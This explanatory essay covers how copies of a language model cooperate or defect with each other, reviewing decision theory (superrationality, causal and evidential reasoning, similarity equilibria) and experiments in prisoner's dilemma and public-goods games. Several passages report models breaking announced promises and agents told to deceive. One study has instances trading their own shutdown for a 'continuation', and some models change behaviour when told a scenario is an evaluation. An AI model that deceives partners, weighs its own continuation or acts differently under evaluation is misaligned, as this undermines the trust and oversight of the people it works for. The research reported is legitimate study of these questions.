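Hofstadter (1985), a cognitive scientist, made the best-known case for cooperating in a magazine column from June 1983, which he later reprinted in a book. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Both players face the same table and know the same facts.
2. If there is one correct choice for a rational player, both will find it.
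3. Both will therefore make the same choice.
4. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation pays more.
5. So the correct choice is to cooperate.

Hofstadter called players who reason this way *superrational*. In an Alignment Forum entry, Demski notes that Hofstadter relied on examples and never published a full theory. One principle Demski draws from these examples is that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if it also controlled the other player's policy.

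A defender of dominance can accept the first three steps. If defecting is the correct choice, both players will work that out and defect, so their choices will still match. Symmetry guarantees that the choices will be the same but doesn't determine what they will be. To get from step 4 to step 5, a player has to treat the two matching outcomes as its options, although it controls only its own move.

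Hofstadter also tried the game on 20 acquaintances. Each made a single choice that counted against all 19 others, for the same payoffs in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57. These people evidently didn't reason identically, so a cooperator couldn't count on the others to cooperate too. Copies of one model come much closer to the identical reasoning that the argument requires.

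In another puzzle from the column, an oil trillionaire writes to 20 leading rational thinkers, offering a prize only if exactly one of them replies. If they all reason alike and make a definite choice about whether to reply, they all choose the same thing and nobody wins. Their best shared strategy is for each to reply with a probability of 1 in 20, which gives a 38% chance that someone wins. Superrational players can share a strategy but can't give themselves different roles, and copies in a divergence game face the same limit.

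### Influence and evidence

Philosophers usually treat this as a disagreement between two theories of choice. In *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it would cause. The copies choose separately, so nothing the row player does can affect the column player. If the row player thinks the column player will cooperate with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, which is at least one point, so the row player should defect even if it is certain that its copy will defect too.

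In *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had performed that act. Suppose the row player thinks its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability *r*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*r*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better when *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

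*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives formal versions of both theories. In simplified notation, with *U*(*o*) as the value of outcome *o*, the value of an act *a* is

Evidential: Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

Causal: Σₒ *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) *U*(*o*)

The "do" means the agent calculates the probabilities as if something outside the situation had set the act. The act can then affect what comes after it, but the agent can't treat it as evidence about what came before, such as the training both copies share.

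The causal theorist's best argument is that an act can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to cause it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a standard example. Suppose smoking and cancer go together only because one gene makes people more prone to both. Giving up smoking would then be a sign of not having the gene, but it wouldn't change anyone's genes or protect anyone from cancer. The choices of two copies also have a common cause, their weights. The developer finished training those weights before the game, so a copy that cooperates to get good news about them can't change them, and it scores at least a point less than if it had defected.

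An evidential theorist can reply that an agent shouldn't ignore information. If an act is more likely in some states of the world than in others, an agent that performs it learns something about which state it is in, whether or not the act had any influence. The evidential theorist can also point to results. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes, evidential agents almost always leave as millionaires and causal agents almost never do. Likewise, two evidential copies would get 3 each and two causal copies would get 1 each. The causal theorist can answer that either evidential copy would have got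 5 by defecting while its partner cooperated.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, offers another route to cooperation. Two runs of one deterministic program on the same input must give the same output, so the agent should choose the output that works best when both runs produce it. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to treat its choice as evidence.

But copies of a language model usually draw their answers at random, which complicates the evidential argument. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time and a copy has this figure. Its own draw is then no evidence about the other copy's draw, and the other copy has a 90% chance of cooperating either way. Defecting has an expected payoff of 4.6 and cooperating 2.7, so even an evidential theorist would defect.

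Now suppose the copy doesn't know whether its model cooperates 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and thinks both equally likely. If it finds itself cooperating, that is evidence for the 90% rate, and it should expect its partner to cooperate with probability 0.82. If it finds itself defecting, that probability is 0.18. Cooperating is now worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. In both cases, two copies would match 82% of the time, so an evidential agent can't decide what to do from the agreement rate alone. Its choice also depends on how much it already knows about its own habits.

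### When a player may not deviate alone

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Fourny (2017) contrasts this assumption of independent choice with superrational play, in which each player assumes that both will pick the same strategy. With copies, a switch by only one player may be unlikely, because whatever led one copy to switch would probably lead the other to switch too.

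Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put a number on this. Let *b* be the probability, from one player's point of view, that the other player makes the same switch. Otherwise the other player stays put. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, then both players using strategy *s* is a *similarity equilibrium* when every alternative *s*′ satisfies

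*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *bs*′ + (1 − *b*)*s*)

If both players are cooperating, a player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too with probability *b*, for a payoff of 1, and to keep cooperating otherwise, for a payoff of 5. The expected payoff from defecting is 5 − 4*b*, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if *b* is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, a player who considers cooperating expects 3*b*, which is no better than the 1 from mutual defection if *b* is at most 1/3.

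These thresholds assume that a player switches completely or not at all. The definition that Kundu and colleagues use also allows randomised strategies, which makes both outcomes harder to sustain. If a player considers defecting with probability *ε* instead of always cooperating, its expected payoff changes by

(2 − 3*b*)*ε* − *bε*²

When *ε* is small, the first term decides the sign, so mutual cooperation is stable only if *b* is at least 2/3. For example, when *b* is 0.6, always defecting lowers the expected payoff from 3 to 2.6, but defecting one time in six raises it slightly, to about 3.02. A copy that makes the same switch also defects only one time in six, and because the two draw separately, they rarely defect together. If both have been defecting and one player considers cooperating with probability *ε*, its expected payoff changes by (4*b* − 1)*ε* − *bε*², so mutual defection is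 stable only if *b* is at most 1/4.

| Switches allowed | Mutual defection is stable | Mutual cooperation is stable | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | *b* up to 1/3 | *b* from 1/2 | Neither is stable |
| Randomised as well | *b* up to 1/4 | *b* from 2/3 | Both players randomise |

When *b* is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is 2/3 when *b* is 1/2.

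The gap between the two thresholds comes from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In their main experiments, Kundu and colleagues used 3, 2, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Cooperating is the better choice when 2*b* is greater than 1, so both thresholds are 1/2 and allowing randomised strategies makes no difference.

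When *b* is 0, nobody follows a switch and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the other player always follows, so the only stable outcomes are those in which everyone uses the best strategy they could all share. That strategy is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas above and a coin toss in a two-option divergence game.

For values of *b* near 1, Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium among *n* players can fall short of the best shared strategy by at most

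*R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)

where *R* is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With two players and *b* at 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% of that range. With thirty players it could be as much as 77%, so the guarantee is of little use for a large swarm unless its members are almost perfectly alike. For some games with more than two actions, there is no similarity equilibrium at all when *b* is between 0 and 1.

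Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how language models behave and leave open whether a rational agent should behave that way. A causal theorist would reject it, since *b* measures correlation and the switch doesn't cause the other player to do anything.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to cooperate that doesn't depend on evidential reasoning. Earlier work had shown that players can cooperate in a single round if they can read each other's source code, but such full access is often unrealistic. In the 2023 paper, each player submits a policy, and both policies then receive a trustworthy signal of how different they are. A policy can, for example, cooperate if the difference is small and defect otherwise. If both players submit this policy and one secretly swaps it for "always defect", the signal changes and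 the other policy defects in response, so the swap gains nothing. Submitting the original policy is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing policies. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this result, because the swap causes the other policy to defect. But the signal must depend on the policies the players actually submit, and a statement in a prompt that the other player is 90% similar doesn't.

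### How models respond to a similarity score

Recent models follow the dominance argument and defect when they have no information about their partner. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in CoopEval, a benchmark of social dilemmas, that recent models consistently defected in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives an average of 0.072 on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation). Only GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes cooperated.

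Kundu and colleagues added one piece of information, telling each of nine models that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They defined similarity as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions in the same strategic problem. They also told the models that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that both saw the same information. Each model made every decision ten times.

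| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |

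When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

The theoretical threshold depends on what the score means. Many of the models treated it as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, these payoffs favor cooperating when the score is above 50%. In a few cases, a model assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. With scores in steps of ten, these thresholds predict full cooperation from 60% and from 80%, the two ends of the range in the experiment. The fit is rough because the more common assumption predicts 60%, and some models cooperated fully only at higher scores.

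Changing the payoffs provides a stronger test. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation so that the theoretical threshold fell to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully from similarity scores of 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the threshold at 50%, hardly changed the models' behavior. This pattern would not be expected if the models were only reacting to the word "similar". With more reasoning effort, Gemini also switched to cooperation more sharply, as the theory predicts.

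The models' written reasoning also suggests self-interest. Another model classified the reasoning by type of argument, and the share that used superrational arguments rose with the similarity score, up to 96%. The reasoning rarely showed concern for the players' combined payoff.

The same premise can lead to defection, as responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini show. In one response at a score of 100%, Haiku reasoned that both players think identically and that defecting is dominant for both, so both would defect. GPT-5.4 mini argued much the same. This reasoning is the objection to Hofstadter's argument described earlier. It treats the shared conclusion as already settled, not as something the player can still choose. This may be why Haiku cooperated less as the score approached 100%, though at 80% some of its responses used the same argument and others calculated that cooperating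 had the higher payoff.

Wording strongly affected some models' choices. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents were "different" instead of the equivalent percentage for "similar", Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Haiku always defected. A player that calculated expected payoffs from the score would treat 80% similar and 20% different the same.

Cooperation also became less common with more than one partner. In a three-player public goods game, each player could keep one point or put it in a pot that grew by half before everyone split it equally. The theoretical threshold is still 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma contributed no more than 42% of the time at any score, and Haiku never contributed. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, at scores of 60% and above.

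### Scores with nothing behind them

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other player will choose. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues named a source for the score. Seven of the ten sources were existing benchmarks, on subjects ranging from expert knowledge to everyday interests such as driving a bus. One was the similarity experiment itself, which should be highly relevant. The other two were random coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent.

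The source of the score made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged models to consider its relevance. Gemini and Haiku cooperated in response to scores based on random tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that these scores were noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

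Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was currently unavailable. Naming any source removed Haiku's odd decline in cooperation at high scores. Its cooperation instead rose steadily and was generally high from 60% upward, so the decline seems to depend on details of the prompt.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models predict what their partner will do and cooperate if doing so benefits them. The models may calculate well but trust the score too readily. The experiment with changed payoffs tests the calculation, and the one with random scores tests whether the model should have trusted the score.

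Five of the models then played each other with similarity scores from real tests. On a test of moral choices, a score based on how often two models gave the same answers led to an average payoff of 1.73, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard knowledge test where the models' answers differed a lot, the average was only 1.02. It rose to 1.62 when a model judged the similarity after reading the other's answers and explanations on the same exam. The judges gave higher scores than a count of matching answers would, although the answers were no more alike.

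### When the other player really is a copy

In these experiments the score was usually just a figure in the prompt. Sinishaw and colleagues, at McGill University, instead tested 13 models in games between actual copies that knew they were facing copies. Each copy gave a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected joint payoff *a*. They turned it into a score:

*s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* ≥ *N*

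*s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if *a* < *N*

*N* is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, *O* is the best joint payoff in the table and *W* is the worst. The score therefore runs from −1 to 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two commercial models in the test, scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in this game and two others. These scores are above the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection, but they are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the joint payoff is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Two players who each tossed a coin would average a joint payoff of 4.5 and score 0.63. If one player always exploited the other, the pair would score 0.75. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark included larger games with up to ten actions. Still,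 a model could score as well as most of these did without reasoning about its copy.

The models were also always told that they faced copies, so we can't tell how much this information changed their play. Kundu and colleagues could compare each model with its own baseline.

In the divergence game, several open-weight models scored below −0.5. With two options, −0.5 means that the copies matched 75% of the time, and −1 means that they always matched. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and it is hard to see how copies with identical contexts could average that much. According to the paper's discussion, the agents had no player number to tell them apart, but the protocol ran them as Player 1 and Player 2. GPT-5.6 Luna may have used those roles to choose different actions.

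Sinishaw and colleagues also put copies into two teams of two or three agents. They ran these games only on the 11 open-weight models (1 to 14 billion parameters) because the commercial ones would have cost too much. With two actions, most models scored below zero when the teams had to coordinate. With three actions, nearly all scored below zero in nearly every game. Two models tied for the best score in the two-action coordination game, 0.13, but one of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12 with three actions. The researchers suggest that the number of combinations grows too quickly for a model to predict how its teammates will divide, though they didn't test this. Larger models might do better.

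### Models that hear their own name

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) varied what models knew about their partner. In their public goods game, two players received 10 points each round and decided how many to put in a shared pot, which grew by 60% and was split equally. Each point contributed therefore returned 0.8 to each player, so keeping everything was the dominant strategy, but both players did better if both contributed. Under the similarity equilibrium, contributing would earn a player more if *b* was above 1/4.

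The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, identified by name. In the first two studies, the claim that a model was playing itself was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The figures below show how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself. The prompt told both players to prioritise the common good in the "collective" columns and their own payoff in the "selfish" columns.

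| Model | Study 1, collective | Study 1, selfish | Study 2, collective | Study 2, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

The Study 1 results under the selfish prompt look like superrationality, since a selfish player that expects its partner to copy it should contribute more. But superrationality doesn't explain why the models would contribute less under the collective prompt. Long and Teplica suggest that the models there may have been wary of defection.

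Study 2 reworded the prompts, didn't ask for reasoning and stopped reminding models each round who their opponent was. The effects shrank and some reversed, but it is unclear which change in the method was responsible.

The models saw the results of each of the game's 20 rounds, so only their first choices were made before they could react to each other's play. In Study 1, knowing the opponent's supposed name changed those first contributions by 2 to 3 points for every model except Llama.

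In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Under the collective prompt, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing with copies of itself, whereas earlier it had contributed less. Under the selfish prompt, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Knowing that the other players are copies can affect cooperation, but this evidence is not enough to predict the direction for a new model or prompt.

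### Shared identity or shared reasoning

Telling a model that the other player shares its name suggests that the player will reason in the same way, and may also make the player seem like part of the same self or group. A researcher can separate these effects by describing the other player as a stranger who will reach the same conclusion, or as a copy who may not.

Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, as part of a study of seven models and over 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as they did with a correlated copy. The researchers conclude that the apparent response to meeting oneself is a response to expected correlation. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it fits the experiments by Kundu and colleagues,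 in which cooperation followed the score and the payoffs. It also suggests that a model would cooperate just as readily with another company's model if it believed the two reason alike.

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why this happens. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" treats itself as part of the world it is predicting and is uncertain about its own decision-making algorithm. If it leans toward cooperation while deliberating, it has evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. The same kind of uncertainty made cooperation worthwhile for the copy that didn't know whether its model cooperated 10% or 90% of the time. The paper proposes an "embedded equilibrium" to replace Nash equilibrium for such agents.

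In their experiments, agents that planned ahead consistently came to cooperate. But as Kundu and colleagues describe the set-up, the agents inferred their similarity from records of past play, either with each other or against the same third parties. Because the agents could see past choices, they weren't coordinating without contact.

Identity seems to matter when a model decides how much to give another. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, put models in a simulated world where each instance had to earn credits to keep running. A model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another instance. The other instance never saw the question, so the model couldn't expect it to return the favor by making the same choice.

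Two of the researchers' descriptions of the other instance gave it the same context as the model up to that point, and differed only in calling it the model's "continuation" or a "fork". GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if this gave its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. An expectation that the other instance would reason the same way can't explain the difference, because it was described as equally similar in both cases. The word "continuation" may have led the model to treat the other instance as itself.

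Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone and valued other models' credits as highly as its own. In another condition, the models were told that the scenario was an evaluation that would run many times, and that success was measured by the average number of credits a model obtained. Fable then valued credits for its continuations and forks more highly than credits for other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative overall, although cooperating with predictable copies would have been especially useful in this condition.

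These findings are compatible with those of Za and colleagues, because a selfish agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects a copy to do the same, but would need some concern for the other instance or some shared goal to make a gift in Perrault and Wilder's basic set-up. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behavior here changes dramatically with the framing of the task, so both results may fail to hold for copies working on a real job.

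## Defecting in the same round of a repeated game

In a repeated game, unlike in a single round, copies can react to each other's moves. Copies of Claude defected together in a repeated game.

In one sentence of its August 2026 report, Anthropic describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, "tanking their overall rewards". Anthropic lists this alongside the shared branch name and story title as another case of agents acting too much alike. But these agents could send each other messages, so they may have agreed on a strategy.

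Anthropic doesn't report the number of agents, rounds or runs, the payoffs, or whether the agents knew when the game would end, and it published no transcript. The cause of the joint defection therefore isn't established. Several causes are possible, and they differ in when they would make the agents defect and in what would stop them.

### Copies with mirror-image histories

The simplest case is two copies that always give the same output for the same input. In round one they have the same context, so they make the same move. Each then reads the same history, in which "you" and "the other player" both made that move, so they choose alike again in round two and in every later round.

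Only joint cooperation and joint defection can occur between such copies. Ten rounds of a two-player prisoner's dilemma can normally unfold in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, but for these copies there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Neither copy ever earns the 5 points for defecting alone. With the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), each joint defection costs both copies 2 points compared with joint cooperation, so after *k* joint defections in ten rounds each has

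30 − 2*k*

points.

| Play over ten rounds | Points for each copy |
|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 30 |
| Both defect in the last round only | 28 |
| Both defect from round six | 20 |
| Both always defect | 10 |

A player that cooperated for nine rounds and then defected alone would have earned 32, but when two identical copies both attempt this, they defect together and each earns 28.

If two copies defect together only in the last of ten rounds, each loses just 7% of its points, which hardly counts as "tanking". In a two-round game, each would lose a third. So unless the payoffs in Anthropic's game were very different from these, either the game was short or the agents defected for many rounds.

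Two copies can exchange messages without diverging if they write at the same time, because identical contexts produce identical messages. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, arranged this by holding back the first message until both agents had written one. If one copy read the other's message before writing its own, their contexts would differ from then on. A label such as "Agent 1" also makes the contexts differ, though perhaps not by enough to change a move.

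### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose the players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player defects, as in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both can foresee that they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that constant defection is therefore the only "subgame-perfect" equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that would be best replies to each other from any point the game could reach.

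The argument is tempting because a player gains by defecting earlier than its partner, but copies that both follow it lose points. If both players plan to defect only in round ten, each gets 28. A player that starts in round nine while its partner waits until round ten gets 24 for the first eight rounds, 5 for round nine and 1 for round ten, or 30 in total. If both start in round nine, each gets 26. With every further step back, a player again gains 2 points if it moves alone, but each player loses 2 if both move. Copies that reason alike would start defecting in the same round.

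How early they should start defecting is disputed. The full argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this too, and so on. It also requires them to keep expecting defection after a long run of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues that relaxes these assumptions. In it, rational players think their partner might be using *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. There are then equilibria in which they defect only close to the end.

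Copies that reason from their similarity would challenge even the first step, as in the one-shot game. They would compare 30 with 28 and favor cooperating in round ten too.

Copies don't need messages to reason this way in the same round, because their prompts often include the round number. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, includes a prompt that lists the current round, the total number of rounds and how many remain.

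Some models clearly change their play when they know which round is last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told them the number of rounds. In the ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Both played against scripted strategies, so the experiment doesn't show what two copies would do. If two copies chose their moves independently at these rates, two Gemini copies would always defect together in round ten. Two Opus copies would both defect only 19% of the time, and exactly one would defect 49% of the time.

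As theory suggests, agents can defect in the last round simply because no later cooperation is left to encourage. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies from every model tested almost always defected in the final round on these grounds. But knowing which round is last doesn't always lead to defection. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the end was uncertain than when the number of rounds was fixed. When told explicitly that it was in the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one.

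*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a clear case of copies failing together at the end of a different game, in which groups paid into a shared pool over ten rounds and had to reach a target. Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna copies that were exactly on pace before the last round reached the target in 92% of 99 games. Groups that were ahead of pace reached it in 27% of 26 games. When a group was ahead, it could still reach the target if one copy skipped the last payment, but too many copies skipped because each reasoned that another would pay.

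### A trigger that every copy sees

Agents might also defect in response to an event during the game. Many strategies cooperate until a partner defects and then retaliate. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 0.3% of the time after its opponent had defected. If five agents that behaved this way played a game where everyone sees every move, and one defected in round four, the other four would almost certainly all defect in round five.

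If this is what happened in Anthropic's game, the transcript should show a lone defection just before the collapse, or some other event that all the agents could see, such as a threatening message. Someone summarising the game could easily leave out the one-round gap between a lone defection and the collapse.

Two perfectly matched copies can't provoke each other like this, because neither ever defects alone. The trigger would have to come from outside, for example from a program that sometimes changes a player's move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues reversed each intended action with a probability of 10%. At that rate, two players that both mean to cooperate would appear to defect in the same round about once in 100 rounds. In the study's 30-round game, the chance of this happening at least once is 26%.

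### Promises that every copy breaks

Anthropic's agents could have all promised to cooperate and then broken the promise for the same reason. A copy that trusts its partner's promise can expect to gain by defecting, but not if its partner also defects.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games where players publicly announced an action before choosing one. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose its real action in private. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. In games with only two actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking their word, where a "gain" assumes that all the other players keep theirs. Identical copies would all see the same opportunity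 and take it together, so that assumption would be false for each of them.

The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make. The models also had no later rounds in which others could punish them. Agents kept their promises much more often in the repeated game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran with Gemma-3-12B. Agents without hidden motives broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke more than 80%.

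It is also possible that Anthropic's agents were following an agreement, such as to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. The messages would show any such agreement.

Messages alone don't seem to be enough to make cooperation collapse. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with messages, in which the players saw the current round number but not the total. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. There was no version with a known last round, so it's unclear whether hiding it kept cooperation high.

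### Testing the partner

An agent may defect just to see how its partner reacts. In one of the "silent" games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe, an agent defected in round six to "probe the opponent's strategy", which it called a calculated risk. Its partner, a copy, happened not to defect in that round. If the habit were strong enough, both would probe in the same round, and each would mistake the other's probe for an attack.

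How many points the agents lose depends on how they respond. Tit-for-tat players would copy each other's defection in round seven and every later round, so a single joint test in round six would leave them with 20 points each instead of 30. If their shared rule forgave one defection, both would return to cooperation in round seven and end with 28 points each.

Testing doesn't depend on a known last round or on messages. It should produce defections in the middle of the game, at about the same point in different runs, and the agents should mention testing in their reasoning.

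Identical agents may share some habits that have nothing to do with their partner. Lorè and colleagues paired small models with their own copies in several games, including one called Harmony, in which one action is better whatever the other player does. Without messages, both Qwen 2.5 7B agents changed their action after every round in 591 of 600 games, and in 73% of those games they chose the same action in each round. The researchers suggest that the model may tend to avoid repeating its last action. Agents like these could defect in the same round of a prisoner's dilemma without any strategic reason.

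### When chance puts copies out of step

Most copies sample their answers at random, so their choices will eventually differ. If each of two copies has a 10% chance of defecting in a given round and they sample independently, both defect 1% of the time and exactly one defects 18% of the time. Five such copies would all defect in that round only once in 100,000 times. If each copy's chance of defecting rises to 95%, perhaps because it is the last round, all five defect 77% of the time. A whole group defecting together is therefore good evidence that something raised every copy's chance of defecting in that round, but it doesn't identify the cause.

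Once one copy defects alone, their histories stop being mirror images. One copy reads that it exploited a cooperator, and the other reads that its partner exploited it. If both play tit-for-tat, they then take turns retaliating. Here is what follows a lone defection in round six, after five rounds of cooperation (C is cooperate, D is defect, and the points for the round are in brackets):

| | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Ten-round total |
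|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to defect | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | 30 |
| Partner | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | 25 |

Both copies benefit from failing to match, since each would have got only 20 if they had defected together in round six.

A single chance move can end this alternation, though. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, tit-for-tat keeps both defecting. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates instead, both return to cooperation. In the silent game with the probe in round six, one agent went back to cooperating while the other retaliated, and then they swapped. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they both defected until the game ended in round 30. Continuous joint defection can therefore start with a defection by only one of the copies.

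Messages can help copies return to cooperation. In a game with messages, two copies of the same agent defected together in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. As in Anthropic's observation, two copies with a message channel defected in the same rounds. The copies in this game didn't know which round would be last, so they couldn't reason back from it, and the random reversals may have contributed to their defections. But they lost only two rounds of cooperation, whereas Anthropic's agents lost much of their reward.

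### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four changes to the game would help, since each should stop or scatter the joint defection under some explanations and not others:

| Cause of joint defection | Hide the last round | Remove messages | Mix different models | Stagger the histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning back from the last round | Stops | Continues | Continues if all the models reason this way | Continues if the last round is the same for all |
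| A trigger that all see | Continues | Continues, unless the trigger was a message | Weakens if the models retaliate differently | Continues if all still see the event |
| Broken promises | Continues, unless the promises concerned the last round | Stops | Depends on which models break promises | Continues if all face the same promises |
| Testing the partner | Continues | Continues | Scatters over different rounds | Scatters over different rounds |

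Researchers often hide the last round by telling players that the game may end after any round. The chance of another round should be high, because players can still reason about how long the game is likely to last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), 65% of Gemini's written reasons took the game's likely length into account when the chance of ending after each round was 10%, and 99% did when it was 75%. At 75%, too few rounds are likely to remain for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation with the payoffs used here, so copies might still all defect for the same reason.

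*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares games of known length with games that have a stated chance of continuing. In whole games, however, changing the instructions also changes the moves that players later react to. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving models fixed records of past play and changing only whether the instructions described a final round or a game that might continue. The models' choices depended on which description they received. Repeating this test with the history just before Anthropic's agents defected would show whether they defected because the game was about to end.

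Removing messages also shortens the prompt, so it needs a control too. Lorè and colleagues replayed saved decisions and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching between rounds by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four irrelevant sentences, including one about the color of the sky, lowered it by 7.4 points. A fair test would compare real messages with both no messages and irrelevant text.

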